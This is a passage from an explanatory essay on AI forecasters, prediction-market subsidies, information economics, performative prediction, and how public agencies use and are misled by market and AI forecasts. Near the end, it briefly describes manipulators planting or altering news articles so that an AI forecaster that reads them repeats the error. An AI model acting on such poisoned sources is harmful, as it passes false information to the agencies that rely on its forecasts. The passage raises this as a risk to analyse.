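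The models may have learned some of their mistakes from people. Spiro found that the models overestimated on largely the same topics as the Metaculus crowd had before ChatGPT. This rests on only five topics, and the pattern disappeared in the later questions. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared, the crowd moved towards the models' answers, but Spiro found no clear influence from the models after allowing for the crowd's general movement towards the true outcome. The test could easily have missed a small effect. In the stock market, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites evidence that orders for shares in hard-to-read companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. Traders relying on the same models could explain this, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

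Models with correlated errors can still be accurate as a group. Aitchison and colleagues cite an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the combined forecast of 12 models matched that of about 900 people. But because the models' errors are correlated, a thirteenth model would add little, and agreement among the 12 is weak evidence that they are right. In Kohli's test, the nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9% of them.

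Developers can restore some independence among bots. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that discussion improves the accuracy of groups of different models but not of groups of copies, and that giving each agent different evidence prevents herding. Different search tools should help for the same reason, but only if they find different facts. Bots that all search for the market price and copy it will share its errors, even if they use different models.

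Some bot makers already choose models that make different forecasts. The best open-source bot in Metaculus's spring tournament, which came 11th, included Grok because its forecasts correlated weakly with those of the other models. Traders have a stronger incentive to differ, because when many of them make the same mistake, the price reflects it and anyone who avoids the mistake has an edge.

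## Whether cheap AI forecasts add new information or replace it

AI forecasters could provide public forecasts on thousands of questions that nobody bets on today. They could also drive out slower research and the people who do it. Which happens depends mostly on whether AI also makes careful research cheaper, and on how much of the useful information exists only in people's heads.

### Questions that no gambler will trade

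Prediction markets are busiest where people enjoy betting. According to Asterisk's essay, sport accounts for roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and only 6,797 of about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket were potentially useful. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it offered weekly contracts on Covid cases and vaccinations, which attracted about $8,000 of trading each. Traders on one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in a week that December. Cases passed that level after the Omicron variant arrived.

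A sponsor can attract traders by paying for the losses of an automated market maker. With the logarithmic rule that Begin and colleagues used, a trader who knows that the true chance is p, and who moves the price from q to p, can expect to make

b × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))],

where b sets the size of the market (it was 100 in their experiment). If the price starts at 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, so a $50 subsidy pays for a market with b = 72. A trader who discovers that the true chance is 80% can expect to make about $14 in this market.

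The subsidy has to be large enough to cover the cost of the research. This table compares a person who spends three hours on a question, at $50 an hour, with the $8 that Scott Alexander paid for an AI forecast:

| Research moves the estimate from 50% to | Subsidy needed for a person ($150) | Subsidy needed for an AI ($8) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or 40% | $5,160 | $275 |
| 80% or 20% | $540 | $29 |
| 90% or 10% | $280 | $15 |

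Marginal Revolution's *Vitalik on AI and crypto* (2024) quotes Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, arguing that people would ignore a $50 subsidy but thousands of AIs would compete for it. *Info Finance* (2024), on the same blog, quotes a later essay in which he imagines millions of small markets, each about a minor decision.

However, the AIs would be competing for the same $14. Once the first one moves the price to 80 cents, the others can't earn anything from the same estimate, so ten AIs that each spend $8 on research would spend $80 to win $14. Buterin answers that the real reward, possibly millions of dollars, goes to whoever builds an AI that predicts well in general. That reward covers the cost of building the AI, but each forecast must still earn back its own cost. At $8 a forecast, a $50 subsidy supports only one AI forecaster, and the sponsor could buy that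 forecast directly for less than the $14 it expects to lose.

Subsidies make more sense if forecasts cost a few cents each, or if the sponsor doesn't know which AI to trust and wants to pay only for accuracy. Even then, more trading may not make the price more accurate. Asterisk's essay found that busier markets were more accurate only among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample.

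### When quick research drives out careful research

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, cheaper information makes prices more informative until everyone has it. *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2017) shows that prices can become less informative if only quick, unreliable information becomes cheaper.

In their model, a contract pays $1 or nothing with equal probability, and people trade it in two rounds. Before the first round, traders can buy a quick analysis. It reveals the outcome with probability θ and is otherwise a coin toss, but its buyers can't tell which. A careful analysis arrives before the second round and shows whether the quick one revealed the outcome or was a coin toss. Noise traders take part in both rounds, and a market maker sets each price at the contract's expected value, given the orders so far. Each kind of analysis has a fixed production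 cost, which its buyers share.

Suppose θ is 75%. If the quick analysis says Yes, the chance of Yes is 87.5%. Now consider one trader who has the careful analysis. If the price is still 50 cents, she has a 75% chance of knowing the outcome and making 50 cents, so she expects to make 37.5 cents. If the quick traders have already moved the price to 87.5 cents, she makes only 12.5 cents when they were right. When their analysis was noise, she sells a contract worth 50 cents for 87.5. Her expected profit is

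0.75 × 12.5 + 0.25 × 37.5 = 18.75 cents,

half of what it was. If the quick analysis is poor enough, however, the careful trader benefits from it. With θ at 20%, quick trading raises her expected profit from 10 cents to 16, because she earns more from correcting other people's mistakes.

With competition and research costs included, a cheaper quick analysis always reduces the demand for careful analysis if θ is above about 29%. Below that, the effect depends on the two costs. Dugast and Foucault measure price informativeness by how far the price's average squared error falls below 0.25, which makes it easy to convert into a Brier score. For θ = 75% and a careful analysis that costs 6 cents per noise trader, their formulas give:

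| Cost of quick analysis, per noise trader | Brier score of the first price | Brier score of the final price |
|---|---|---|
| Too high for anyone to buy it | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 6 cents | 0.138 | 0.099 |
| 5.8 cents | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| Free | 0.109 | 0.109 |

When the cost of quick analysis falls from 6 to 5.8 cents, the market for careful analysis collapses because its possible profits no longer cover its fixed cost, however many traders share that cost. Even when quick analysis is free, the final price is less accurate than it was when nobody could afford quick analysis. The early price is much more accurate, so someone who needs a forecast immediately still benefits.

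Dugast and Foucault prove that cheaper quick analysis makes the final price less accurate whenever careful analysis is cheap enough for its buyers to outnumber the noise traders. When careful analysis costs more, as in this example, cheaper quick analysis can make the final price more or less accurate. If nobody would have bought careful analysis anyway, cheaper quick analysis makes both prices more accurate.

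Cheaper careful analysis never makes either price less accurate in this model. AI may well provide it, since the forecast that Alexander bought took five minutes and cited 212 sources. The risk is greater for research that AI can't do cheaply, such as commissioning a poll. If AI forecasters have already moved the price most of the way to the right answer, trading on the poll may no longer earn enough to cover its cost.

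### Studying the traders instead of the event

Suppose a buyer pushes the price of an election contract from 50 to 55 cents. The buyer may have seen a private poll, or may just like the candidate. A program that can tell these two kinds of buyer apart makes money by selling to the candidate's fans, even if it has no other information about the election.

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2017), in *Long Run Growth of Financial Technology*, modelled the choice between the two kinds of research. Investors have a limited capacity K for processing data, which grows as technology improves. They divide it between learning about a company's dividends, with precision f, and learning about the noise in other people's orders, with precision x:

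f² + χx² ≤ K.

The constant χ is the relative difficulty of studying orders. The best division is

x = (1/χ) × (C/D)² × f,

where C is how strongly the price responds to news about dividends and D is how strongly it responds to noise.

When technology is poor, C is close to zero. Prices contain almost no information, so removing the noise from them is pointless, and investors study only dividends. As C rises, studying orders becomes more valuable. In a simulation based on S&P 500 data, the study of orders grew so quickly that investors did less research on dividends than before, even though their total capacity had increased.

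Yet prices became steadily more informative. For example, if traders discover 100 facts and the price reflects half of them, it reflects 50. If they later discover only 80 but the price reflects 90% of those, it reflects 72. Prices would become less informative if research fell fast enough, but in the model, less research leaves less to learn from other people's orders, so investors go back to researching dividends. *Long-Run Growth of Financial Data Technology* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2020), the published version, also concludes that investors keep studying both dividends and orders.

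Farboodi and Veldkamp warn that the model overstates the average improvement because it has only one risky asset. With many assets, investors may concentrate on a few and leave the rest unstudied. Obscure prediction markets could have the same problem, because a contract's orders contain no information for a program to extract if no informed person trades it.

### What happened when funds adopted AI

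In *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, Huang and You followed 3,642 actively managed US stock funds and 6,626 stocks from 2010 to 2023. They counted a fund as an AI fund from the quarter in which it first hired a manager whose published biography showed AI expertise. By 2023, 172 funds, about 8% of the sample, met this definition.

If a fund tends to buy shares before a company's earnings rise, its trades contain information about those earnings. Huang and You measured how this link changed after a fund adopted AI, compared with a similar fund that didn't. They then made the same comparison for share prices, using companies with an existing shareholder that adopted AI:

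| Change after adoption | Earnings 1–4 quarters ahead | Earnings 9–12 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Link between a fund's trades and earnings | +0.499 | −0.530 |
| The same, for stocks the fund held throughout | +0.541 | −0.504 |
| Link between share prices and earnings | +0.042 | −0.050 |

All six changes are statistically significant. In dollars, the first row can be illustrated by a company with $1 billion in assets and a purchase worth 0.267% of the fund's portfolio, which is one standard deviation. Relative to the matched funds, such a purchase after adoption signalled about $1.3 million more earnings growth over the next year than one before adoption, and about $1.4 million less in the third year.

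The effect on prices is harder to believe. Suppose one company's market value, relative to its assets, is twice another's. The estimates in the last row imply that after a shareholder adopted AI, the earnings difference predicted by that gap grew by about 3% of assets for the next year and shrank by about 3.5% for the third. Those are very large changes to result from AI adoption by one shareholder, who may own as little as 1% of the company. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, though the long-term decline was not statistically significant on one alternative measure of price informativeness.

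A fund might also hire an AI expert because it has already decided to trade faster. To account for this, Huang and You predicted each fund's AI adoption from its managers' ties before 2010 to universities strong in AI and from its distance to AI hubs, neither of which should affect its strategy directly. The pattern held, and it strengthened after 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. These tests make it likely that AI caused at least part of the shift.

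When an existing shareholder adopted AI, companies' spending on research and equipment also became less responsive to their share prices. Huang and You interpret this as managers relying less on share prices because they had become a poorer guide to the long term. They add that investment didn't necessarily get worse, since managers may have better information of their own.

Most of these data predate ChatGPT, and the result may not carry over to language models. Huang and You argue that older AI methods had too few examples to learn from, because a decade of quarterly data gives fewer than 30 three-year forecasts, most of which overlap. Language models can also draw on written history and expert reports. Yang and colleagues found the reverse of the funds' pattern on Kalshi, where leading models did best against the market long before an event. But Huang and You give a second reason that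 still applies, which is that money from a long-term forecast arrives late and a lot can go wrong in the meantime.

### False patterns

Cheap analysis also lets traders test many more ideas, most of them wrong. *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (Simonian, 2026), a report for the CFA Institute, gives the example of an investor who uses a language model to test 10,000 possible signals. If none of them works, about 500 will still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Other investors with similar models will find many of the same 500. When they all buy shares based on the same false signal, the price rises and the signal appears to work, which attracts more buyers.

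The calculation applies to investors who don't adjust for the number of tests. If they divide the 5% threshold by 10,000, they can expect to find 0.05 false signals instead of 500, but a real signal then needs more than five times as much data to pass. Simonian also points out that developers keep changing their models, so a signal that depends on one version may be obsolete before anyone has tested it properly. Investors can avoid this only by keeping an old version in use.

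Simonian argues this without data on how often such false patterns move prices. Some evidence suggests that mass searches are less of a problem. Chen and colleagues used one to find accounting ratios that held up about as well in later data as the predictors in published research. Prediction markets also limit the damage, because a contract eventually pays $1 or nothing, whatever traders believed. Shares have no settlement date, so a false pattern can survive for longer.

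### Whether people will stop forecasting

People may lose interest in forecasting once they can't win. The best available figures are for the Metaculus Cup, from *AI forecasting in 2026*:

| Season | Field in which Metaculus ranked its bot | Forecasters who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 551 | 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 539 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | 54 |

There is no sign of people leaving in these figures, but they end just before an AI first won the Cup, in summer 2026. Metaculus (2026) also excludes bots from the Cup's prizes, so people can still win money when a bot comes first, but traders on Kalshi have no such protection.

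People may also stay and let AI do the forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved their accuracy by 24% to 28%. But if they all consult similar models, a crowd of 1,130 contains fewer independent opinions than its size suggests, and participation figures don't measure the difference.

Only about fifty people answer most of the Cup's questions, so the crowd forecast could suffer if a few dozen left. Even if each of them is less accurate than the best AI, their mistakes probably differ from the AI's.

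### Forecasts that stay private

The companies with the best forecasts may not publish them. Preseen's founder used his system to trade on Kalshi, and FutureSearch sells its answers to customers. Trading puts some of the forecast into the market price, but if a manufacturer buys a forecast to plan production and doesn't trade, the forecast doesn't affect the price.

Private forecasts reduce public information only if they would otherwise have been published. A company that exists only because it can sell or trade on its forecasts doesn't cause such a loss, because it would not otherwise have made any. The loss would come from people who used to post good forecasts on Metaculus and now sell them or keep them for trading. It is unknown how many people have done this.

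Private forecasts are also becoming much easier to get. Astral Codex Ten contrasts the $8 answer with one from a team of human superforecasters, who might charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. The more serious problem is that nobody scores private answers. A customer who asks one question about 2040 can tell a good forecasting company from a bad one only by its record on public questions.

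### What a market adds to asking an AI

For many questions, asking an AI is better than opening a prediction market. Alexander wanted to know how likely the US rate of colds was to halve by 2040. FutureSearch's AI estimated 7%, Preseen's estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. If a market priced this at 15 cents, few traders would tie up money until 2040 to correct it. The three estimates could share a mistake, but they are a reasonable starting point and were available within minutes.

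An AI forecaster can also explain its answer and respond to follow-up questions. In an Asterisk essay, the head of FutureSearch predicts that readers will prefer a chatbot's answer to a market price even when it is less accurate. He is probably right, which is a reason to keep scoring AI forecasts in public, since a good explanation can make a bad forecast more persuasive.

AI forecasters still depend on markets, however. The baseline models on ForecastBench do badly on market questions without the market price. Better systems rely less on prices, but many AI forecasts would get worse if markets closed because everyone asked an AI instead.

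Markets can also pay people for private information. In June 2025, according to Asterisk's essay, prediction markets gave a 58% chance of a US strike on Iran that week, while many Middle East experts dismissed the idea. The strike happened. Some traders may have had inside information, or they may just have read the public signs better. An AI forecaster can get better at reading public signs, but it can't use a fact that nobody has written down or told it.

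AI doesn't make this kind of information much cheaper. Suppose AI forecasters, using public sources, put the chance that a factory will open on time at 30%. A builder on the site knows that it is really 2%. In the market with a $50 subsidy, she can expect to make about $20 by moving the price from 30 cents to 2. If she wants $2,000 for her trouble, the sponsor needs a subsidy of about $5,000, however cheap AI becomes. (If her employer has told her to keep the delay secret, the sponsor is also paying her to break a promise.)

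The sponsor can still save money by opening the market at the AI forecast. If the $5,000 market opens at 50 cents, AI traders can expect to collect about $600 for moving the price to 30 cents, a forecast the sponsor could have bought for $8. If it opens at 30 cents, traders with only the AI's information can expect to earn nothing, and the builder can still make her $2,000. This is riskier for the sponsor, which could lose up to $8,700 if the factory opens on time. But on average it pays less, and only to traders who have information that the AI forecasters don't.

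## What it means for public bodies that act on AI-assisted forecasts

A forecast can help a flood agency decide whether to put up its barriers even if every trader already has that forecast, because the agency doesn't need to beat the market.

Suppose a flood agency can put up temporary barriers that cost $30 million and prevent $100 million of damage if the river passes flood level. It should put them up when the chance of a flood is above 30%. Its staff estimate 28%, so they plan to leave the barriers in storage. Then a better forecast puts the chance at 33%. At that chance, the barriers prevent an average of $33 million in damage for $30 million, so the forecast is worth $3 million.

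A trader with the same information would earn far less. Suppose a contract on the river level costs 28 cents, and the price rises by 1 cent for every 1,000 contracts she buys. After Kalshi's taker fee, she can expect to make about $60. If the price is already 33 cents, she makes nothing, but the agency can still save $3 million by looking up the price.

### Which errors matter to a decision

More accuracy doesn't always lead to a better decision. For the flood agency, a correction has value only if it moves the estimate across 30%:

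| Agency's estimate | Correct estimate | Improvement in expected Brier score | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 29% | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 28% | 33% | 0.0025 | $3 million |
| 50% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.1600 | $10 million |

Other agencies have other thresholds, and across many of them the Brier score is a better guide. Suppose each agency has $100 million at stake, and their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Correcting an estimate from 50% to 52% changes the decision for the 2% of agencies with thresholds in between. Those agencies save an average of $1 million each, which is $20,000 per agency when averaged across all agencies. In this setup, the average saving is always half the improvement in Brier score multiplied by the amount at stake. The improvement here is 0.0004. A trader would need 10,000 questions to detect an edge that small, but it is worth far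 more to these agencies than the $8 an AI forecast might cost.

An agency needs a numerical probability to use a threshold. At a panel that Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reported on, Tetlock complained that experts prefer phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. The flood agency should leave the barriers in storage at 20% and put them up at 80%, so it can't use the phrase to decide.

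### Forecasts that change the outcome

An agency can't affect whether the river rises, but many forecasts concern things it can change, such as whether the town floods. Suppose the risk of flooding is 40% without barriers and 5% with them, and the agency puts them up whenever the published forecast is above 30%. If the forecaster publishes 40%, the agency puts up the barriers and the risk falls to 5%. If she publishes 5%, the agency does nothing and the risk stays at 40%. No published forecast can be right, because any number above 30% will be too high and any other number will be too low.

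A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a bank has a 5% risk of failing when depositors trust it and a 60% risk when they expect a run, then a forecast of either 5% or 60% could be correct if depositors believe it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both problems under the term performative prediction, which means prediction that changes the outcome it is about.

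According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the economists Grunberg and Modigliani proved in 1954 that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be correct. Their proof relies on people responding gradually to the forecast. Suppose the agency protects none of the riverbank at a forecast of 20%, all of it at 40%, and a steadily rising share in between, and that the risk and the cost change in proportion to the share protected. A forecast of 27.3% is then correct, because it leads the agency to protect 36% of the bank, which reduces the risk to 27.3%.

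But this correct forecast leads to a poor decision. Protecting 36% of the bank costs $10.9 million and leaves $27.3 million in expected damage, for a total of $38.2 million. Protecting all of it would cost a total of $35 million. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that forecasts can always meet strict calibration standards, even when they shape outcomes, but warns that such forecasts aren't always desirable.

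In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied what happens when developers keep retraining a model on outcomes that its own predictions have influenced. They call a model performatively stable if its predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that result from acting on them, and they worked out when retraining leads to such a model.

In the flood example, suppose each year's forecast is the previous year's flood rate across many similar towns. If agencies act only when the forecast reaches 30%, it alternates between 40% and 5%, and the towns have barriers only every other year. With the gradual response, a one-point rise in the forecast lowers the risk by 1.75 points, so each correction overshoots and the forecasts still end up swinging between 5% and 40%. If a one-point rise lowered the risk by only 0.7 points, the swings would shrink each year and the forecast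 would settle.

Retraining only reduces prediction error, so it may correct the forecast without improving the decision. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes between wanting an accurate prediction and wanting to influence what happens, as when a doctor predicts an illness to prevent it. Similarly, a flood agency would rather keep a town dry than have its flood forecast prove correct.

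The simplest remedy is to forecast something that the agency can't affect, such as the river level. When there is no such quantity, the agency can ask for two conditional forecasts, one for each decision. "40% without barriers and 5% with them" can be correct whatever the agency does. The agency also needs to know how much the barriers reduce the risk, which is the difference between the two forecasts. Here that is 35 percentage points, worth $35 million, or $30 million after the cost of the barriers.

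### When an agency follows the market

The same loop can make market prices and private forecasts less informative. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) examines whether a central bank could keep inflation on target by reacting to private forecasts of it. Suppose the target is 2%, and forecasters notice something that will push inflation to 4% unless the bank raises interest rates. If they forecast 4%, the bank raises rates, inflation is 2% and their forecast is wrong. But if they expect the bank to succeed and forecast 2%, the bank leaves rates alone and inflation rises to 4%.

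In Bernanke and Woodford's model, the economy usually has no equilibrium in which people's expectations are correct if the central bank strictly targets private forecasts. Other rules that rely on forecasts can allow several equilibria, just as the bank run had two correct forecasts. Bernanke and Woodford conclude that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank needs its own explicit model of the economy.

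Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2010), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, found a similar problem for bank regulators who watch share prices. Suppose a sound bank's shares are worth $90, while an ailing bank's are worth $60 without a rescue and $90 with one. If investors expect the regulator to rescue the ailing bank, both banks' shares trade at $90, and the regulator can't tell from the price which bank needs help.

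A regulator with good information of its own can still use the price, because its inspectors may be able to tell which of the two banks is in trouble. In an earlier version of the paper, Goldstein, Bond and Prescott found that proposals to supervise banks by market prices work only if the regulator's own information isn't much worse than the market's, which makes prices a poor substitute for inspectors.

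Acting on a market price can also discourage informed traders from revealing what they know. Suppose a contract on whether the town will flood costs 28 cents, and a trader knows that the risk without barriers is 40%. If she buys enough to push the price above 30 cents, the agency puts up the barriers and her contracts are worth 5 cents each. She does better not to push the price that high, so the agency gets no warning. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) models this effect for speculators in a company's shares. *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) concludes that a government should sometimes commit to relying less on market prices, and to being less open, so that traders still have a reason to reveal their information.

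A conditional contract solves only part of this problem. If the exchange refunds everyone when the agency puts up the barriers, the trader no longer loses money when the agency acts on her warning, but she doesn't make any either. The agency would have to ignore some warnings to give traders a reason to bet. AI has an advantage over a market on these questions, because the agency pays for the forecast whether or not it acts.

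### Asking what a decision would do

Agencies most need conditional forecasts, but AI has been worse at them. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around November 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question meant. Models have improved a lot since then, and the institute is preparing a new test. The experts Alexander spoke to expected AI to improve gradually at such questions and thought it was still behind the best superforecasters.

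Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the agency's question. Suppose half of all towns are at high risk and half at low risk. Barriers halve the risk in both, but the agency's engineers know which towns are which and protect only the dangerous ones:

| Town | Flood risk without barriers | Flood risk with barriers | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 70% | 35% | Puts up barriers |
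| Low risk | 10% | 5% | Nothing |

A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of town it is should give a 35% chance of flooding if the agency puts up barriers and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Both figures are correct, but anyone who reads the difference between them as the effect of barriers will conclude that barriers cause floods. The figures differ because the agency's decision is evidence about which kind of town it is.

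Alexander's own example is an election. If the economy is likely to be bad whenever the Democrats win, that may be because a bad economy helped them win. He reports that adding more conditions is a possible remedy. If the forecaster is told that the town is high-risk, her two answers become 70% and 35%, which do measure the effect of barriers. Ten such yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations. No human team would forecast all of them, but an AI could. At $8 per combination, this would cost about $8,200, a small fraction of the $30 million price of the barriers.

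This works only if the conditions include everything that affects both the agency's decision and the outcome. If the engineers rely on something missing from the AI's information, such as a crack in a dam, the answers will still be misleading. At least one company tries a version of this method, according to Alexander, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

Such a study is difficult because nobody can see what would have happened under the other decision. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game, to avoid this problem. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play from that point many times to measure the effect of the change and compare it with the AI's forecast. The results may show whether AI can tell causes from correlations, though they won't show how well it forecasts real floods.

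An agency can also create its own evidence by deciding some close cases at random. If the risk is 60% and barriers would halve it, they prevent an average of $30 million in damage and cost $30 million, so deciding by coin toss costs nothing on average. Because the toss doesn't depend on anything about the town, a later difference between protected and unprotected towns shows the effect of the barriers. Few officials would want to defend a coin toss after a flood, however, so this is easier for small, frequent decisions than for rare and dangerous ones.

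### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have had particular trouble predicting AI progress, which many agencies now have to plan for. Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win that summer's Metaculus Cup, and one did.

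If those two forecasts had been right and the events unrelated, the chance of both happening would have been less than 1%. But people remember the surprises and forget the forecasts that turned out well, and several surprises can have a single cause, such as one unusually good generation of models. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is a special problem. Still, an agency has good reason to be suspicious of low forecasts of AI progress, because the errors have repeatedly been in the same direction.

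The correction matters most for cheap precautions. Suppose preparing for a new AI capability costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million in harm. At a forecast of 5%, the agency shouldn't prepare. But if events that forecasters put at 5% have happened 15% of the time in this field, it should prepare. An agency would need many more than two examples to estimate that correction well.

A public body can also consult other people. Astral Codex Ten points out that AI experts have predicted AI progress better than superforecasters have. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, asked two AI forecasters about the chances of a US–China treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They put the chances at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement is working for such a treaty, didn't accept these figures because he thinks the question is unlike the ones AI forecasters have proved themselves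 on. He may be right, but people also have a motive to believe this about forecasts they dislike.

The UK government plans for AI with scenarios, descriptions of possible futures that officials can use to test a policy. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set first developed in 2023. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the five scenarios range from slower progress than expected to a take-off with large economic effects. Using scenarios protects officials from relying on one bad forecast, because they have to consider fast progress even if they think it unlikely. But an agency can't judge whether a $10 million precaution is worth buying without estimating how likely each scenario is.

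### What agencies use now

Central bank researchers have studied prediction markets closely. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, a staff paper published by the US Federal Reserve, compared Kalshi's prices with older forecasts of interest rates, inflation and unemployment:

| Forecast | Compared with | Result for Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate, about 150 days ahead | New York Fed's survey of professionals | Very similar error |
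| Interest rate, one day ahead | Interest-rate futures | Significantly better |
| Headline inflation | Bloomberg's survey of economists | Significantly better |
| Core inflation and unemployment | Bloomberg's survey of economists | About the same |

Kalshi's most likely outcome was correct the day before every Federal Reserve meeting since 2022. This is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because the Fed tries not to surprise people and the prices may only reflect what officials have already hinted. Diercks and colleagues think the Fed can therefore use the prices to check whether people have understood it. For instance, the market's probability of a cut in July 2025 rose to 25% after two Fed governors spoke, then fell after a strong jobs report.

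A market also gives the Fed more detail than a survey. Kalshi has separate contracts for different levels of inflation or growth, so officials can see how likely traders think an extreme result is. The prices also update all day instead of every six weeks. Diercks and colleagues recommend the data to policymakers, but their staff paper isn't an official Fed position, and it doesn't show that the Fed has based any decision on Kalshi's prices.

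Several governments have used crowd forecasting. Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* that British intelligence analysts ran a forecasting site called Cosmic Bazaar, which has closed. US intelligence officers had a play-money market, also now closed, where they could draw on classified information. Ukrainian officials put questions to Glimt, a Swedish site. Some of the answers feed into Ukraine's analysis of public sources, according to Adam Siegel, whose company sells forecasting software to governments.

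According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the Swedish Defence Research Agency is behind Glimt. RAND, a US research institute, worked with Glimt and Metaculus to ask all three crowds of forecasters the same questions about a ceasefire in Ukraine. Norway's defence research institute ran a tournament from 2017 to 2020 to study how well people can predict events such as Russian military aircraft entering Norwegian airspace (FFI, 2022).

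These programmes depend on political support as well as accuracy. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions* describes a market on Middle Eastern stability that DARPA, the US defence research agency, unveiled in 2003 and cancelled a day later because the public and Congress objected to "betting on death". AI forecasts avoid that objection because nobody has to bet.

Agencies have also bought machine forecasts, though the documented purchases aren't of the AI forecasters that compete on Metaculus. In *NGA awards Commercial Acquisition to Geospark Analytics for Real-time Operational Insights* (2021), published before ChatGPT's release, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced a contract of up to five years for a system that monitors events and forecasts threats. Seerist, which sells a similar product, says that more than 50 government agencies use it and that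 a US military service has adopted it. A UK defence contract on Contracts Finder, the government's procurement site, pays for software that sorts text for a team studying the future. The team still makes the forecasts itself and expects them to improve because it will have more time to think.

None of these documents shows a public body buying probabilities from a company such as FutureSearch, Mantic or Preseen in 2025 or 2026. Some public bodies may have done so without announcing it, and any official can ask a chatbot a question. Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the UK Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to check AI output. A ministry that doesn't track its AI use can't tell how many of its decisions depend on it.

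Other plans are still research or proposals. In 2026 DARPA invited companies to build a system that forecasts conflict from local radio in countries with little online news. The agency wants warnings two weeks ahead instead of a few days, and wants precision, the share of warnings that turn out to be right, to rise from about 80% to 90%. A system could get 90 of 100 warnings right and still miss 900 other conflicts. DARPA acknowledges this and plans to measure missed events later. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the US think tank SCSP, proposes that intelligence agencies first agree on shared data and then develop models to assist their analysts.

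DARPA's project could add something that a better chatbot can't, because a village radio station has information that no AI can find by searching the web, as does the builder who knows that the factory will open late.

### Moving the forecast to move the agency

Once an agency acts on a price, somebody may want to change it. Suppose the flood contract, which is based on the river level, is correctly priced at 28 cents, and a company that rents out barriers wants the price above 30 cents so that the agency will act. If buying 1,000 contracts raises the price by 1 cent, the company can raise it to 31 cents by buying 3,000. The company loses less than $100 on average, including Kalshi's fee. The agency then spends $30 million to prevent an average of $28 million in damage.

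Other traders are supposed to stop this. Anyone who knows the contract is worth 28 cents can make 3 cents by selling at 31, so the company has to keep buying to hold the price up. On this view, manipulators are noise traders whose losses attract people with better information.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how well traders correct manipulated prices. In each of 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people mostly play for status and donations to charity, they randomly raised the price by five points, lowered it by five points, or left it alone. Other traders reversed some of the change, mostly in the first week, but the rest was still visible after 60 days. A second experiment, in markets with a currency users could exchange for dollars, gave similar results.

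The random design makes this strong evidence, since earlier studies of real manipulation had to guess what the price would otherwise have been. But the experiment doesn't show that larger price changes would last. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their changes lasted because a five-point move still looked plausible. When the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and then cancelled them, their effect disappeared within about 20 minutes. Still, a five-point change is enough to take the flood agency across its threshold.

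Rasooly and Rozzi found that markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more activity, or a copy on another site that gave people a second source of probabilities. An AI forecaster could be that second source for markets that have no copy. It won't help if it just repeats the market price, as many entrants in ForecastBench's tournament seem to do. The agency would then see a price of 31 cents and an AI forecast of 31%, and might think the forecast confirms the price.

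Manipulators can also target the sources an AI reads. In On Point's *How prediction markets have found their way into American politics*, guests discussed Emanuel Fabian, a journalist whom bettors pressed to change his reporting so that they would win. The journalist Kate Knibbs said she didn't think the case was isolated. An AI that relies on a changed article will repeat the error, even if it is given no market prices. Planting a false article may also cost less than moving a busy market, because no trader earns money by correcting it.

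The documented cases of manipulation involve people who wanted to win bets or elections, such as politicians who bet on themselves to look more popular. Siegel believes that Russia is trying to corrupt Glimt's forecasts, but Ingber's account of the interview gives no evidence for it. So people do manipulate markets and sources, but these accounts document no attempt to manipulate an agency's decision, though the threat is plausible. The Atlantic Council's *Weaponizing the odds* recommends that platforms guard against the foreign threat by disclosing large positions in sensitive markets and looking for unusual trading.

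### Shared models and in-house judgment

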